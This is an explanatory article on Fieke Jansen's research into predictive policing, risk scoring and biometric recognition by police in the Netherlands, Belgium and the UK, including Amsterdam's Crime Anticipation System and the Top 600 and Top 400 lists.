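# Fieke Jansen's research on data-driven and predictive policing in Europe

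## What did Fieke Jansen study, and how?

Fieke Jansen is a Dutch researcher who studied how European police forces use data to predict crime, score people for risk, and recognise faces and voices. She did most of this work between 2018 and 2022 at the Data Justice Lab, a research group in Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Cultural Studies. The main result was her doctoral thesis, *Data-driven policing* (2022), for which she interviewed police in the Netherlands, Belgium and the UK, and people who challenge what the police are doing.

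Before she studied policing, Jansen worked on privacy, digital security and human rights at the non-profits Tactical Tech and Hivos, according to the Mozilla Foundation's short biography, *Fieke Jansen*. After her doctorate, she turned to the environmental effects of digital infrastructure as a co-leader of the critical infrastructure lab at the University of Amsterdam.

### Data justice

The doctorate formed part of DATAJUSTICE, a project on migration, work and policing led by Lina Dencik of the Data Justice Lab and funded by the European Research Council. Its subject was datafication, the process of turning more and more of social life into data that institutions use to make decisions. The DATAJUSTICE project started from the view that such data sorts people into categories and affects some more heavily than others, so focusing on individual privacy misses much of what is at stake. The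 alternative, called "data justice", is to judge a data system by its effects on social justice and power. In *Data Justice*, the European Commission's summary of the results on CORDIS, the researchers report that public debate kept returning to privacy, free expression and biased algorithms and lost sight of collective and economic rights.

Jansen (2019) wrote a blog post after spending five days at a winter school in Seville, where computer scientists presented ways to make models fair by reducing bias and error. She objected that they sometimes overlooked the unjust settings in which people use the models. Applied to policing, her objection implies that a risk score could be equally accurate for every ethnic group and still do harm if police used it to target people they already stopped too often. Her approach is also limited because it focuses on unequal harm and does not measure whether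 a tool reduces crime, which is probably the first thing a police chief would ask.

The research on policing began with a seventeen-page working paper, *Data Driven Policing in the Context of Europe*. Jansen dates it to 2018, but it is dated 2019 in the Commission's list of project publications on CORDIS. The list also includes a 2021 article with Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik on a European voice-identification project, a 2022 book chapter on predictive policing in cities, and a 2022 report on the Top 400, an Amsterdam crime-prevention programme. The thesis describes the research most fully.

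### What counts as data-driven policing

Researchers have called the police use of data "predictive", "intelligence-led" and "algorithmic" policing. Jansen found each label too narrow and used "data-driven policing" to cover databases, prediction, risk scoring and recognition technology. The term includes both a phone app for looking up licence plates and a statistical model that ranks burglars.

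Predictive location policing, or hotspot prediction, is one of two forms of predictive policing. It forecasts where and when certain crimes are likely, so that police can send patrols there. In slides from August 2020, *The full force of the state*, Jansen distinguishes two designs. Near-repeat models use only the type, time and place of recorded crimes, while time-space models also use data such as weather, holidays, population and distance to the nearest motorway. Most of these tools are used to predict what the Dutch police call high-impact crime, which includes burglary, robbery and serious violence.

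Data-driven risk scoring, or predictive identification, selects or ranks people by their supposed likelihood of offending or becoming victims. Some tools flag people whose incidents are becoming more frequent or more serious. Others pick out the members of a group that police have already defined, such as the most prolific robbers. A few are meant to estimate which members of such a group will move from minor to serious offences.

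The person-scoring tools in the slides all use police data, and location models depend on it heavily. Police records contain the crimes that people report and the crimes that police go looking for. Jansen makes the stronger claim that predictions from such records reflect police activity, not crime. This is more convincing for drug offences, which officers discover mainly by searching for them, than for burglary, which victims usually report.

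### The gap and the questions

When Jansen began, the debate about these tools rested largely on American cases. It had started with products such as PredPol, HunchLab and Palantir in US police departments. In one of the best-known studies, the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac re-created PredPol and showed how historic police data could send officers back to Black and Brown neighbourhoods that they already over-policed. Jansen accepted this work as a warning about possible futures, but complained that it left open what police actually do with such systems, especially in Europe.

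Simon Egbert, Matthias Leese and others had already done fieldwork on location prediction in Europe, and legal scholars had examined the rules. But nobody had charted the range of technologies that European police forces were developing, and risk scoring and recognition had received less attention than hotspot maps. Statewatch's *New technology old injustice* (2025) has since helped narrow the gap by bringing together research on prediction systems and databases in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain.

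Jansen first asked what data justice means in the context of policing. As her interviews progressed, she replaced this question with two more specific ones: what data-driven policing is, and how datafication and police power affect each other. She defines power as the ability to manage or control what others do despite their resistance. Following the sociologist Max Weber, she adds that those who hold power in a democracy have to justify it.

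Jansen studied data both "as practice" and "as struggle". Studying data as practice means asking what people do with a system: who wanted it, what problem they hoped it would solve, how it fits into the working week and what changes around it. She took this idea from the media scholar Nick Couldry, who had proposed it for studying media. Studying the software alone could show how a score is produced, but not that managers ignore the score or use it to get another agency to join discussions. Studying data as struggle means asking who objects, on what grounds, and whether the police respond. Jansen needs both approaches because she treats police power as something that police claim and others accept or contest.

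Jansen's approach draws on critical realism, a philosophy of science associated with Roy Bhaskar. It holds that social structures exist whether or not anyone perceives them, and that researchers can study them only through events in a particular place and time. Jansen gives the example of crime falling after a police force introduces a predictive programme. The programme may have caused the fall, but so might better social services or cheaper electronics, which are less worth stealing. Her methods could not identify causes of this kind, and she did not set out to do so.

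### Interviews, meetings and documents

Jansen carried out 56 semi-structured interviews, asking prepared open questions and following up where needed. Twelve were with experts who had an overview of police technology in their country or in the EU, including police officers, regulators and technologists. Another 24 were with "police practitioners" working on particular systems, a loose label that covers Amsterdam city officials and staff of data protection authorities as well as district chiefs, data scientists and biometrics specialists. The other 20 were with civic actors, Jansen's term for the campaigners, lawyers, community workers and organisations that respond to police use of data. They came from bodies such as Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and the European Network Against Racism (ENAR).

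Most interviews lasted between sixty and ninety minutes. Because of the pandemic, Jansen held all the civic interviews and half of those on recognition technology over Zoom. She transcribed the recordings, coded them by hand and grouped the codes into themes drawn from the interviews rather than set in advance. She identifies speakers only by a basic description, such as "Dutch team lead", because so few people work in this field that a job title and a city could identify someone.

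Between 2018 and 2021 she also attended meetings of both camps. In October 2019 she went to a Dutch police round table on ProKid-23, a model that scores adolescents and young adults. Over three years she also joined meetings in Amsterdam where lawyers prepared a possible case against the Top 400. The third source was grey literature, meaning material that commercial publishers do not control: police manuals, evaluations, policy documents and campaign reports. She used it to check facts from interviews.

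### What the mapping study found

To get an overview before choosing cases, Jansen combined the 12 expert interviews with a reading of 44 websites and 30 reports from police, governments, oversight bodies and civil society. She sorted the results into four investment trends.

Databases receive funding because other tools depend on them. The UK Home Office awarded IBM £12 million to help merge three national systems, which held arrest and custody records, intelligence about allegations, and number-plate sightings. One oversight expert expected analytics to be added once the merged system was running.

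Operational support means letting officers do desk work while on the street. The Dutch police built an app called MEOS for scanning identity documents and registering offences on a phone, and 35,000 officers were using it in 2017.

Real-time recognition covers number-plate cameras and software that identifies faces and voices. South Wales Police received £2.6 million from a government fund to lead the testing and deployment of facial recognition. The UK had about 8,500 number-plate cameras, but the experts mentioned them only in passing. Jansen reads this as a sign of how quickly a visible surveillance tool becomes ordinary.

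Prediction was the least settled of the four. Kent Police spoke publicly about using PredPol against theft and burglary, then stopped in 2018.

Kent's experience was common enough for Jansen to call data-driven policing "ephemeral", meaning that forces try many tools and most never become part of daily work. Judging by her 2020 slides, this description seems to fit location tools better than tools that score people. Among the location tools, three commercial products tried in Britain had come to a halt, the Dutch Crime Anticipation System was active, and she put a question mark beside three German tools and an Italian one. Of the eight tools for scoring people, five were active, two were in development, and one, the London police's Gang Matrix, was suspended.

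A disappointing trial does not always end a project, either. The Crime Anticipation System did not work as a source of alerts for patrol cars, so the Dutch police gave its forecasts to managers who draw up staffing rosters. *The Digital Leviathan*, a later doctoral thesis on the Danish police platform POL-INTEL, similarly describes promised effects and new working methods that rarely materialized in full.

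Jansen also used the mapping to choose two technologies to study in depth. These were risk scoring and biometric recognition, which police usually introduced as separate projects meant to add something new. She left out database projects because they were too diffuse and too far from daily police work to isolate, and location prediction because other scholars had already covered it. The risk-scoring cases were the Top 600 and ProKid in the Netherlands and two British models, from the West Midlands and Hampshire. The recognition cases came from the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and an international voice-identification project.

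### Why these countries

Jansen first narrowed the field to northern Europe because, according to an official who inspects police data protection across the Schengen area, northern countries could afford serious investment in police IT and poorer southern ones could not. Within the north she chose places with what she calls a "just-do-it" culture, a preference for quick solutions over long preparation. A Belgian police manager described the Dutch attitude as "let's just do it and see where we end up". He traced it to Anglo-Saxon influence and recognised it in some Flemish units too. A former Dutch team lead said that Amsterdam was known for its stubbornness and would rather build a tool itself than wait for the national organisation. In the UK, the director of a privacy organisation linked the culture to officers' careers, saying that those who bring in new technology look like change-makers.

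Jansen included Brussels as well, because the EU sets data protection rules for police and pays for security research.

The evidence for a shared culture is thin, consisting of a few remarks by people describing themselves or their neighbours. It was enough to justify studying these places. But because the forces were chosen for their readiness to experiment, the sample cannot show how eager European police are in general. It also largely leaves out cautious forces, which might have explained why some decline these tools.

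### Who is missing, and what the cases cannot show

Jansen's department in Cardiff had no standing relationship with any police force, so she relied on contacts and cold emails to reach practitioners. She concedes that those who agreed to talk were the ones open to an outsider. Many people working on risk scoring ignored her requests or turned them down after years of bad press. The British practitioners she approached about facial recognition declined or would not speak on the record, so that case study leaves out the UK.

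A larger gap is the absence of the people the systems select. In *Law enforcement and policing*, the DATAJUSTICE project originally promised to ground the research in the experiences of particular communities, but the thesis relies on civic actors instead. Jansen explains that most of the tools were in their infancy and that she did not want to drop into communities merely to extract material from them. The first reason is weak for the Top 600, which had been running since 2011. The second is a serious ethical consideration, but it leaves organisations to speak for people who may see things differently, as Jansen acknowledges.

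She was also closer to the critics than to the police. She sat on the advisory board for Williams and Kind's *Data-driven policing* (2019), a report for ENAR on discriminatory policing. As a Mozilla fellow, she and Chander wrote *Why EU needs to be wary that AI will increase racial profiling*, an opinion piece that called for limits on predictive policing. Those ties probably gave her access to campaigners that most academics don't get. They are also a reason to give particular weight to her reports of police reasoning that her allies would not have expected.

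Jansen does not present the cases as a strict comparison between countries. The forces differ too much for that. The Netherlands has one national police force, Belgium has a federal force and 185 local ones, and England and Wales have 43 separate forces. She studied only one or two systems per country, so she could look for patterns that recur across them but could not say whether a difference came from the tool, the law or the local organisation. Jansen recommends that future research cover eastern and southern Europe. She also recommends studying police work on the street, because she mostly interviewed managers and specialists and seldom the officers who act on a score.

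## How do the Dutch prediction systems work?

Dutch police have forecast where crime will happen, and they have worked with the city of Amsterdam to list people for extra control and help. Jansen's 2020 slides showed most of these systems as active, but few remain in the form she described.

| System | What it picks out | Method | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime Anticipation System (CAS) | Squares of 125 by 125 metres | Statistical model | Police phased it out from December 2025 |
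| Top 600 | Repeat offenders in high-impact crime | Fixed criteria | Amsterdam planned to replace it in 2026 |
| Top 400 | People aged about 12 to 23 with shorter records | Fixed criteria, plus one trial of a risk score | Probably renamed, with a replacement planned for 2026 |
| ProKid-12 | Children under 12 | Patterns in police records | Police phased it out in 2019 |
| ProKid-23 | Adolescents and young adults under 23 | Risk score from police records | Not yet built in December 2022 |

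### The Crime Anticipation System

Amsterdam's police used to plan patrols by "gut feeling" and with hotspot maps, which blur the locations of past incidents into larger areas of high and low crime. CAS replaced this with a calculated risk for each small part of the city. Dick Willems, a statistician who joined the force in 2012, designed the system. He explains the method in *CAS*, a set of slides with results up to March 2014.

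The first step was to lay a grid of 38,416 squares over the map. Willems excluded squares that held only pasture, water or other empty ground, leaving about 11,500. For each remaining square, the police assembled data at two-week intervals over three years, producing 78 data points per square and 897,000 in all.

Each data point combined recent crime figures with facts about the place. The crime figures covered the square and neighbouring squares over several periods, from the last two weeks to the last six months. The facts included demographic and economic statistics, the number of bars, coffee shops and banks, the distance to the nearest motorway exit, and the distance to the nearest known offenders.

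Willems then used a neural network, a statistical model that can capture complicated combinations of factors, to link these data to the crimes of the following two weeks. The inputs had to be information police could have had at the time. Otherwise the model would have looked accurate only because it used later information.

A simplified version in the slides shows how the risk builds up. An average square had a 1.4% chance of a burglary in the next two weeks. If the last burglary there was less than three months ago, the chance was 4.7%. It rose to 6.1% if the ten nearest known burglars were also less than 400 metres away on average, and to 7.2% if there had been a burglary in the past four weeks. About 93 in 100 squares at that highest level would have no burglary in the next two weeks.

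CAS coloured the riskiest 3% of the map. In the two weeks from 22 February 2014, 45 of Amsterdam's 218 burglaries (21%) fell inside the coloured area, about seven times as many as random colouring would catch. So did 14 of the 58 muggings (24%). Willems also counted "near hits", which came to 41% of burglaries and 62% of muggings. If these were crimes in adjoining squares, they are less impressive, because a square and its eight neighbours cover nine times the area of the square alone. The slides do not compare CAS with the old hotspot maps, so it is unclear how much the neural network added.

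A second model estimated which weekdays and eight-hour shifts were riskiest. The software produced new maps automatically every two weeks, but analysts chose where and when to send officers. They also looked up what was happening there and who was causing problems, and wrote a briefing for the shift.

Before introducing CAS nationally, the police tested it with teams in Enschede, Groningen-Noord, Hoefkade and Hoorn. Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst evaluated this pilot for the Dutch Police Academy in *Predictive policing* (2017). They interviewed 14 people from the teams, surveyed staff, and examined the numbers of burglaries, total crimes and entries in police records. They focused on working habits, because even an accurate forecast has no effect unless someone acts on it. During the pilot, the regional forces were also merging into one national police, which gave many officers new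 colleagues and new areas. Any change in crime could therefore have come from the reorganisation as easily as from CAS.

In May 2017, DutchNews reported that the Amsterdam trials of CAS had been so successful that the system would go nationwide by the end of the year (*Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings*). Nine years later, the justice minister still described its exact operational value as unclear.

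After the patrol-car alerts failed, the police kept using CAS nationally to help plan staffing every two weeks. Jansen concludes that a tool with money and supporters inside the police will become part of police work one way or another. But Willems's slides show that CAS already guided staffing in 2014, when it took priority in planning for Amsterdam's flexible teams and for two districts. The patrol-car alerts therefore look more like a failed extension of CAS than its original purpose.

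Some of the inputs described residents rather than crimes. *The Politics and Biases of the "Crime Anticipation System"* (2018) identifies three data sources: the central crime database, municipal population records and Statistics Netherlands. DutchNews mentioned residents' age and sex, and the minister gave income, age, household composition and socio-economic status as examples. None of these accounts mentions ethnicity, but the "demographics" in Willems's slides could have included it. Income can also stand in for ethnicity where migrants live mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

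The police stopped using the neighbourhood statistics after 2022. The final version appears in the government's public list of algorithms, under the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. It used two kinds of indicator: incidents of a given crime in and around the square over 12 weeks, and the number of known suspects of that crime who lived nearby. A logistic regression turned them into a probability. In its basic form, this method gives each indicator a weight and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

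p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × incidents + c × suspects))

Here p is the chance of a crime in the square, and analysts estimate a, b and c from past data. CAS had thus moved from a time-space model towards a simpler near-repeat one. CAS still depended partly on police activity, because officers decide whom to record as a suspect.

The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. Minister Van Weel said in written answers to the lower house of parliament that CAS had helped some teams but no longer met the police's standards for algorithms, and that the benefits did not justify the work of fixing it (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). He also said the crime data came from reports by citizens and businesses, but did not mention the suspects' addresses. Jansen's conclusion that a well-supported tool will stay in some form held for several years, until the police's own review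 led them to phase out CAS.

### The Top 600

The Top 600 is a list of people, chosen by a much simpler method. Amsterdam started it in 2011 after a series of violent robberies, some of them fatal. The mayor wanted to reach a small group of repeat offenders whom arrest and punishment had not deterred. The city runs the programme with the police, prosecutors, the public health service and others. Their "care and control" approach combines quick punishment for new offences with help for problems such as debt, unemployment and addiction.

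The programme's chief information officer explained the selection to Jansen. About 15,000 people in the police systems had some link to a high-impact crime in the previous five years. Analysts kept those whom police had arrested as suspects in such a crime during that period and had also suspected of a serious offence in the last two years. This left 2,000 to 3,000 people, a group the analysts reduced further by shortening the time limits.

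They then checked the names against prosecution records. To qualify, a person needed an appearance before an examining magistrate and at least one conviction in the past five years, and three or more contacts with prosecutors. The rules for people under 21 were looser. The agencies discussed the result and agreed on a final list. They repeated this process twice a year.

The intended size of the list influenced the selection criteria. According to the evaluation by the justice ministry's research centre, WODC (2023), almost 1,200 people met the first, broader criteria in 2011, so the organisers narrowed the criteria to keep only the most serious offenders. Someone just outside the list might therefore differ little from someone on it.

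Jansen calls this a "relatively simple" risk-scoring model, but it hardly produces a score. The government's Algorithm Register describes the selection as only adding up criteria such as arrests. Each agency supplies the names of people who meet its part of the criteria, and analysts identify those who meet them all. Nobody calculates how likely a particular person is to reoffend. The prediction is the assumption that people with the most serious recent records are likely to offend again. This makes the list easier to explain than a neural network, but it also leaves no individual forecasts to check against later events, as Willems could check the coloured squares.

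As burglary and robbery declined, the city added criteria for drugs and violence. The information officer told Jansen that drug gangs were recruiting young men with minor records, who might soon have a gun or orders to hang a grenade on a door. The new criteria cover people under thirty whom police have arrested in the past five years both for selling hard drugs and for violence, threats or possessing a weapon. They must also have either two recent prison or community service sentences, or a sentence for certain drug, weapon or serious violent offences. These rules probably miss many of the recruits the officer described until they commit a more serious offence.

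The WODC evaluation led Amsterdam to change its Top600 programme. NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) reports that the programme was not preventing further offences and that a comparable group outside it reoffended slightly less. The researchers thought the members' problems might be too severe, and that staff did not seem to be following the plan. Mayor Femke Halsema announced a new name and method for 2026, with more frequent checks on whether the programme was still useful and proportionate for each person. *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from the neighbouring municipality of Amstelveen, adds that the new method will also replace two related programmes, Veilig Alternatief ("Safe Alternative") and Doorgroeiers.

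### The Top 400

The Top 400 applied the same approach to younger people with shorter records. Jansen examined it in *Top400* (2022), her report for the Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP), a Dutch group that supports human rights cases. Her evidence was more than 4,000 pages that Amsterdam released after a freedom of information request. The pages contained nothing from the young people or their families.

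The programme grew out of a promise by Amsterdam's 2014 governing coalition to turn the Top 600 into a Top 1000. Officials replied that there was no pool of suitable people to add, so the city created a separate list for "young high potentials", who it feared would go on to commit more serious crimes. Districts named their worst troublemakers, and analysts looked for what those people's police and care records had in common. Jansen objects that this turned local officials' ideas of nuisance into seemingly objective criteria.

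Under the criteria the city published in 2021, a young person could qualify with an arrest for a high-impact crime in the past five years and three of seven other warning signs. These signs included truancy, changing primary school three times, an arrest between the ages of 12 and 14, and involvement in domestic violence, even as a victim or witness. PILP also describes a second route that required only an arrest and other police contacts, possibly by people close to the young person.

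Halsema replied a week later in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022). Her letter gives stricter rules, which require at least two arrests, one of them for a high-impact crime, and three warning signs. She adds that 88% of those on the list in 2022 were already under a court-imposed measure when they were added, and that police had arrested 70% for a high-impact crime in the past year.

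These figures make it hard to describe the teenagers on the 2022 list as just a nuisance, but they do not show what happened earlier. Jansen's documents cover 2014 to 2019, when the list held only about 200 people and councillors asked whether the city could stretch the criteria. Halsema denies that political pressure loosened the criteria and points out that the list never filled up. She also writes that the criteria always required two arrests, but her letter describes a 2016 trial that required only one.

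Selection lasts at least two years. A "director" from the city or a partner agency draws up a plan and coordinates everyone involved. The young person may get help with school, debts or treatment, and sometimes money for clothes, transport or a gym. The school has to report absences to the director. The city also employs street coaches through a foundation to deal with nuisance, and they can enforce a curfew or report an expensive new scooter. Programme staff noted that police kept asking one boy for his ID in the street.

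Leaving the list depends partly on police records. A person can leave after going twelve months without becoming a suspect, but being suspected of two offences in that time can add another year. Extra police attention could therefore keep someone on the list. However, Gemeente Amsterdam gives the average stay as two years and one month, which suggests that long extensions were rare.

Care services also screened the younger brothers and sisters of those selected, and the public health service screened their parents if staff suspected mental illness. Halsema denies any "family screening" and says that help was tailored to each case. But Jansen cites an email from the health service that describes a screening of the family's income, debts, addictions and criminal relatives. For the new method planned for 2026, Amsterdam dropped the aim of keeping siblings out of crime. NL Times reports that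 the city had come to see this aim as stigmatising.

Families cannot appeal against a listing because the city does not treat it as a formal decision. They can ask for personal data to be deleted and can object if the mayor refuses, but no such objection had succeeded by December 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Leijten, Kwint en Van Nispen (allen SP)* (2022).

"Safe Alternative" is probably the Top 400's later name. Officials proposed renaming the programme in 2019 to separate it from the Top 600, and the Algorithm Register now describes Safe Alternative and the Top 600 together.

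### ProKid

ProKid is closer to a personal risk score. It began with a police forensic psychologist who objected to waiting to help children until they turned twelve, when Dutch law allows prosecution. ProKid-12 covered children under that age. It combined incidents at a child's home address with the number, frequency and severity of incidents in which the child was a suspect, victim or witness. A child who had done nothing wrong could therefore come to police attention because of violence at home. The police passed their concerns to care services rather than acting on the result themselves.

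For ProKid-23, the designers dropped the home address and added the records of co-suspects. They reasoned that parents have less control over adolescents and that friends have more influence. The inputs were the person's age and gender, the number of co-suspects, and the incidents and police "activities", such as neighbourhood checks, involving the person or any co-suspect. Someone could therefore score higher because of what a friend had done, or because officers checked on the pair more often. A friend's record counted only if the two shared at least one police registration.

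An intermediate version, ProKid Plus, estimated the risk that someone aged 12 to 18 would commit at least one robbery. Amsterdam used it once, in July 2016, to place 125 people on the Top 400. Each of them also had at least one arrest, and staff checked every case by hand. The city then stopped using the tool because families found it hard to understand how it weighed risk factors.

Halsema says the city explained to families at the time why it had selected them. But PILP quotes an internal briefing that instructed staff not to tell parents about ProKid or the likelihood of an offence. The 125 stayed on the list for the full two years after the city stopped using the tool.

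Jansen's descriptions of ProKid were partly out of date when she gave them. Her August 2020 slides list ProKid-12 as active, and her January 2022 thesis describes it as still in development. But the justice minister told the Tweede Kamer in December 2022 that the police had phased it out in 2019. Another set of her slides, *When policing meets care; a Dutch approach to preventing crime*, puts ProKid-12 and the Top 400 in the same row of a table. According to the minister, Amsterdam never used ProKid-12 for the Top 400. The minister also said that the police had yet to build ProKid-23 or decide whether to use it.

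The slides also list RTI-G, a tool for selecting people likely to be violent, as active. Police could arrest and search the selected people more often. They decided to drop the tool in August 2023, within days of an investigation by the website Follow the Money. DutchNews' *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023) reports that experts had called the tool ethically and statistically poor.

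## Why do police adopt these systems, in Jansen's account?

CAS and the Top 600 both lasted for years without clear evidence that they prevented crime. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation for why police adopt predictive systems, which is that good forecasts let the same number of officers prevent more crime.

Jansen (2024), in *The Practice of Predictive Identification*, finds little evidence that police develop or buy these tools to save resources. She argues instead that police follow an "organisational optimisation logic", adopting data tools to fix problems they see in their own organisation and to look competent. She bases this on the views of the police she interviewed, who blamed crime partly on the offender and partly on the police for failing to prevent it. On this view, better records, closer work with other agencies and new technical skills can all count as crime prevention,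 even when nobody has shown that they reduce crime.

### Three meanings of risk

In her thesis, Jansen says that practitioners use the idea of risk to measure behaviour, justify interventions and coordinate agencies.

The measuring starts when politicians describe a problem in vague terms and expect the police to find the people responsible. The Top 600's information officer said that politicians gave "very soft descriptions" of young drug recruits, which analysts had to turn into criteria based on arrests and sentences. These criteria describe people by their worst recorded conduct, because police databases seldom mention a steady job or a trusted adult. Some practitioners replied that such advantages count indirectly, by keeping people out of the records. Others doubted this, because extra police attention creates more records.

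The same criteria then justify the intervention. The information officer knew of people who belonged on the Top 600 but were left off because prosecutors had charged them with kidnapping or a drug robbery, which did not count as high-impact crimes. The officer would not add them, since exceptions would weaken the legal case for everyone else's selection. This refusal makes more sense as a way to keep the list defensible against challenge than as a way to predict reoffending as accurately as possible. Jansen's evidence on this point comes almost entirely from one interview, because the Top 600 was the only one of her four risk-scoring cases in use.

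Risk also gives agencies a reason to work together. Each knows only part of a person's situation, and a shared list lets them decide who is best placed to act. Dutch officials call this a "one government" approach. The information officer said it "costs a lot of time and energy", which Jansen takes as evidence against the idea of doing more with less. This evidence is weaker than she suggests, because an expensive programme could still save money if it prevented enough robberies.

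### Two British models

West Midlands Police gave Accenture, its consultancy partner in a wider digital overhaul, access to police data and asked what it could find. Accenture found a link between offending in a group before age eleven and committing serious violence later. A detective superintendent remembered thinking "blimey, that is interesting", but the police thought acting on a prediction about young children would be too contentious. They applied the method to known offenders instead.

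The model they were developing covers people who commit crimes for material gain, such as theft, fraud and robbery. It first scores the harm each person has caused to separate low-harm from high-harm offenders. It then estimates how likely a low-harm offender is to become a high-harm one, using fifty variables from eight police databases. The variables cover how recent, frequent and serious the person's offences are, along with any history of drugs, guns or violence. The developers put more weight on leaving out people who would not escalate than on catching everyone who would. The police planned to give the results to offender managers, who run an existing programme of supervision and help.

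Those managers had not asked for the model. The superintendent said that if someone had asked for the force's most pressing problem, "this probably would not be it". The project's main purpose was to show what a new in-house data team could do. This is Jansen's clearest case of police starting with a method and then looking for an acceptable use for it.

In Hampshire, a chief superintendent was building a model of domestic abuse as part of his doctoral research. British police already used Dash, a checklist of 27 questions that officers ask a victim, often at the scene. He thought the scene was a poor place for an interview and found that officers' skill varied widely. But the domestic abuse professionals in his ten focus groups defended Dash because it gave agencies a common language and recorded the victim's view of the danger.

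He therefore kept the checklist and combined the answers with police records, such as the suspect's age at the first offence and how often the victim had suffered abuse before. A low score means the model predicts no arrest for domestic abuse in the next few years. A medium score means it predicts at least one arrest for a less serious offence, and a high score means it predicts an arrest for an offence such as rape, murder or grievous bodily harm. Because the model predicts arrests, it could give a low score to someone who keeps abusing a partner without the police finding out.

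The chief superintendent's case fits the usual explanation better than the West Midlands case does. He wanted more accurate forecasts so that agencies could prevent serious violence, although he also saw a chance to build the police's technical skills. When Jansen interviewed him, he did not yet know whether his force could afford the model.

### Faces and voices

People working on risk scores talked to Jansen mostly about problems inside the police, while those working on face and voice recognition talked more about how the police looked to outsiders. She therefore distinguishes an internal version of the optimisation logic from an external one.

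Catch, the Dutch police's face-comparison system, searches 2.4 million photographs of suspects for people who resemble someone in an investigation photo. Two experts check the shortlist independently, and their unit reports the more cautious conclusion. The system has an obvious practical benefit, since officers previously searched by hand, asked colleagues or sometimes had the picture shown on national television. But a crisis sped up its adoption. During the pilot, intelligence suggested that a suspect in the 2016 Belgian terror attacks was hiding among asylum seekers in the Netherlands, and the deputy police chief ordered the biometrics unit to buy and deploy the system. The unit's lead specialist doubted that the police would otherwise have had it by the time of the interview.

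The same attacks led the Belgian federal police to test facial recognition at Brussels airport. They compared passengers with about twenty wanted criminals and some volunteers from the airport staff. An officer looked at the results only now and then, and the system once confused a young blonde woman with a man in his sixties who had glasses and a moustache. The police nevertheless announced the trial in a press release. A policy adviser said the police wanted to show they were "really taking additional efforts" to prevent another attack. The Belgian police data regulator learned of the trial from that announcement and stopped it, because the law allowed this kind of automated collection only for number plates.

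The city of Amsterdam created an opportunity for the police when it made the area around the Johan Cruijff Arena a test site for new technology before the 2021 European football championship. The police developed a camera system that would turn each face into a set of numbers, discard the picture and link the numbers to a ticket. After a fight, officers could narrow their search to a few ticket holders. The police innovation manager agreed that facial recognition was disproportionate at football matches. He said the police "had to come up with a use case" for the site, and he hoped to use the privacy design elsewhere.

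The Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP) began with a more specific need. Islamic State was publishing videos of killers with covered faces, so investigators had only their voices to identify them by. The EU helped pay for the research, which cost €10 million according to Biometric Update's *Interpol develops massive international voice biometrics database*. The software compares an unknown voice with recordings from police files, intercepted calls and social media. To narrow the search, it also estimates "soft biometrics" such as the speaker's gender, age, language and accent.

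Jansen, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2021), in *Biometric identity systems in law enforcement and the politics of (voice)recognition*, studied the project through interviews, public documents and freedom of information requests. They argue that this filtering lets police sort voices by difference as well as identify a person. A search for a man who speaks Arabic with a Saudi accent brings in many people whose only connection to the suspect is how they sound. The Intercept (2018) reported that the samples would include YouTube and Facebook recordings of people who might not know that police were using their voices. The project's staff stressed that the software could also benefit bystanders by screening out a suspect's relatives on a tapped phone line.

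It is unclear how much police use the software. Jansen and colleagues call it Interpol's third-largest biometric database. But Interpol's *Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP)* describes a research project that developed a speaker identification engine and ended in 2018. Staff told Jansen they had worked with research data and had not intended to use recordings from real crime scenes.

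### Crises, money and managers' fears

A Belgian programme manager told Jansen that the country's national police database became possible after the Dutroux affair, a series of kidnappings and murders of girls in the 1990s. The 2016 attacks then brought funding for a plan that was "already on paper". The government set aside an extra €110 million to improve data exchange and support officers in the field, which led to the iPolice project.

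Belgium signed a €299 million contract for i-Police in 2021 and cancelled it in late 2025, after paying €75.8 million. An internal report found that the supplier had not fully delivered any part of the project, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgian minister faces questions over failed i-Police project*. An audit published in 2023 had already found unclear priorities and a lack of vision, according to VUB, a Brussels university. The attacks helped the police get money but did not settle what they needed. Like the end of CAS, the failure of i-Police counts against Jansen's view that well-supported tools survive in some form.

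In Britain, the pressure came from budget cuts as well as new money. One oversight expert said that police budgets had fallen by 25% in ten years. The cuts gave forces a reason to look for savings. Other public services were shrinking too, which left officers to deal with more mental health emergencies and missing patients. The Home Office also offered short-term grants through its Police Transformation Fund, which rewarded forces for starting projects whether or not they saved money. A police adviser complained that the grants encouraged forces to start data projects without a clear goal.

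Some managers resisted these systems. In her 2024 article, Jansen adds a fourth meaning of risk, the expectation to intervene. Once a tool has flagged someone, doing nothing is risky for the police, because politicians and journalists will ask why they ignored the warning if that person later commits a violent crime. A Dutch district chief said that police chiefs also feared a return to the late 1980s, when youth and neighbourhood officers had become more like social workers. An adviser on ProKid-23 asked whether this was police work at all, and whether anyone would act on the tool's warnings. Such doubts may help explain why the police had still not built ProKid-23 by the end of 2022.

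The wish to look competent can lead police to reject a tool as well as adopt one. Danish police put off exploring facial recognition because it was politically "too much of a hot potato", while Belgian police announced a trial to the press. Jansen has too few cases to show when concern for reputation leads police to adopt a tool and when it makes them cautious.

### Data legitimacy

Jansen's broader concept, data legitimacy, describes how the use of data becomes part of the negotiation over whether police power is justified. She draws on the criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe, who treat legitimacy as a dialogue in which the police claim a right to use power, the public responds, and the police may have to answer. She also takes up the political theorist David Beetham's idea that power has to be justifiable by a society's values. She adds that trust in data has become one of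 those values, so it affects all three parties to the negotiation.

The police use data visibly to present themselves as modern and to support their claim to authority. The Amsterdam innovation manager expected people to blame the police if they had a tool that could prevent a serious crime and did not use it. People disagree about what is wrong with these systems, so the police have some choice over which objections to answer. Jansen thinks they prefer objections they can answer with a technical or procedural safeguard to challenges to police power itself.

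The third party is the bodies that authorise the police, such as ministers, city governments and regulators. They provide money, test sites and rules, and Jansen argues that they too have come to see data as a superior way to govern. The data protection officials she interviewed were keen to say that they did not oppose technology. A regulator can help to justify a system by setting conditions for it, but regulators do not approve systems automatically, as the Belgian regulator's decision on the airport trial shows.

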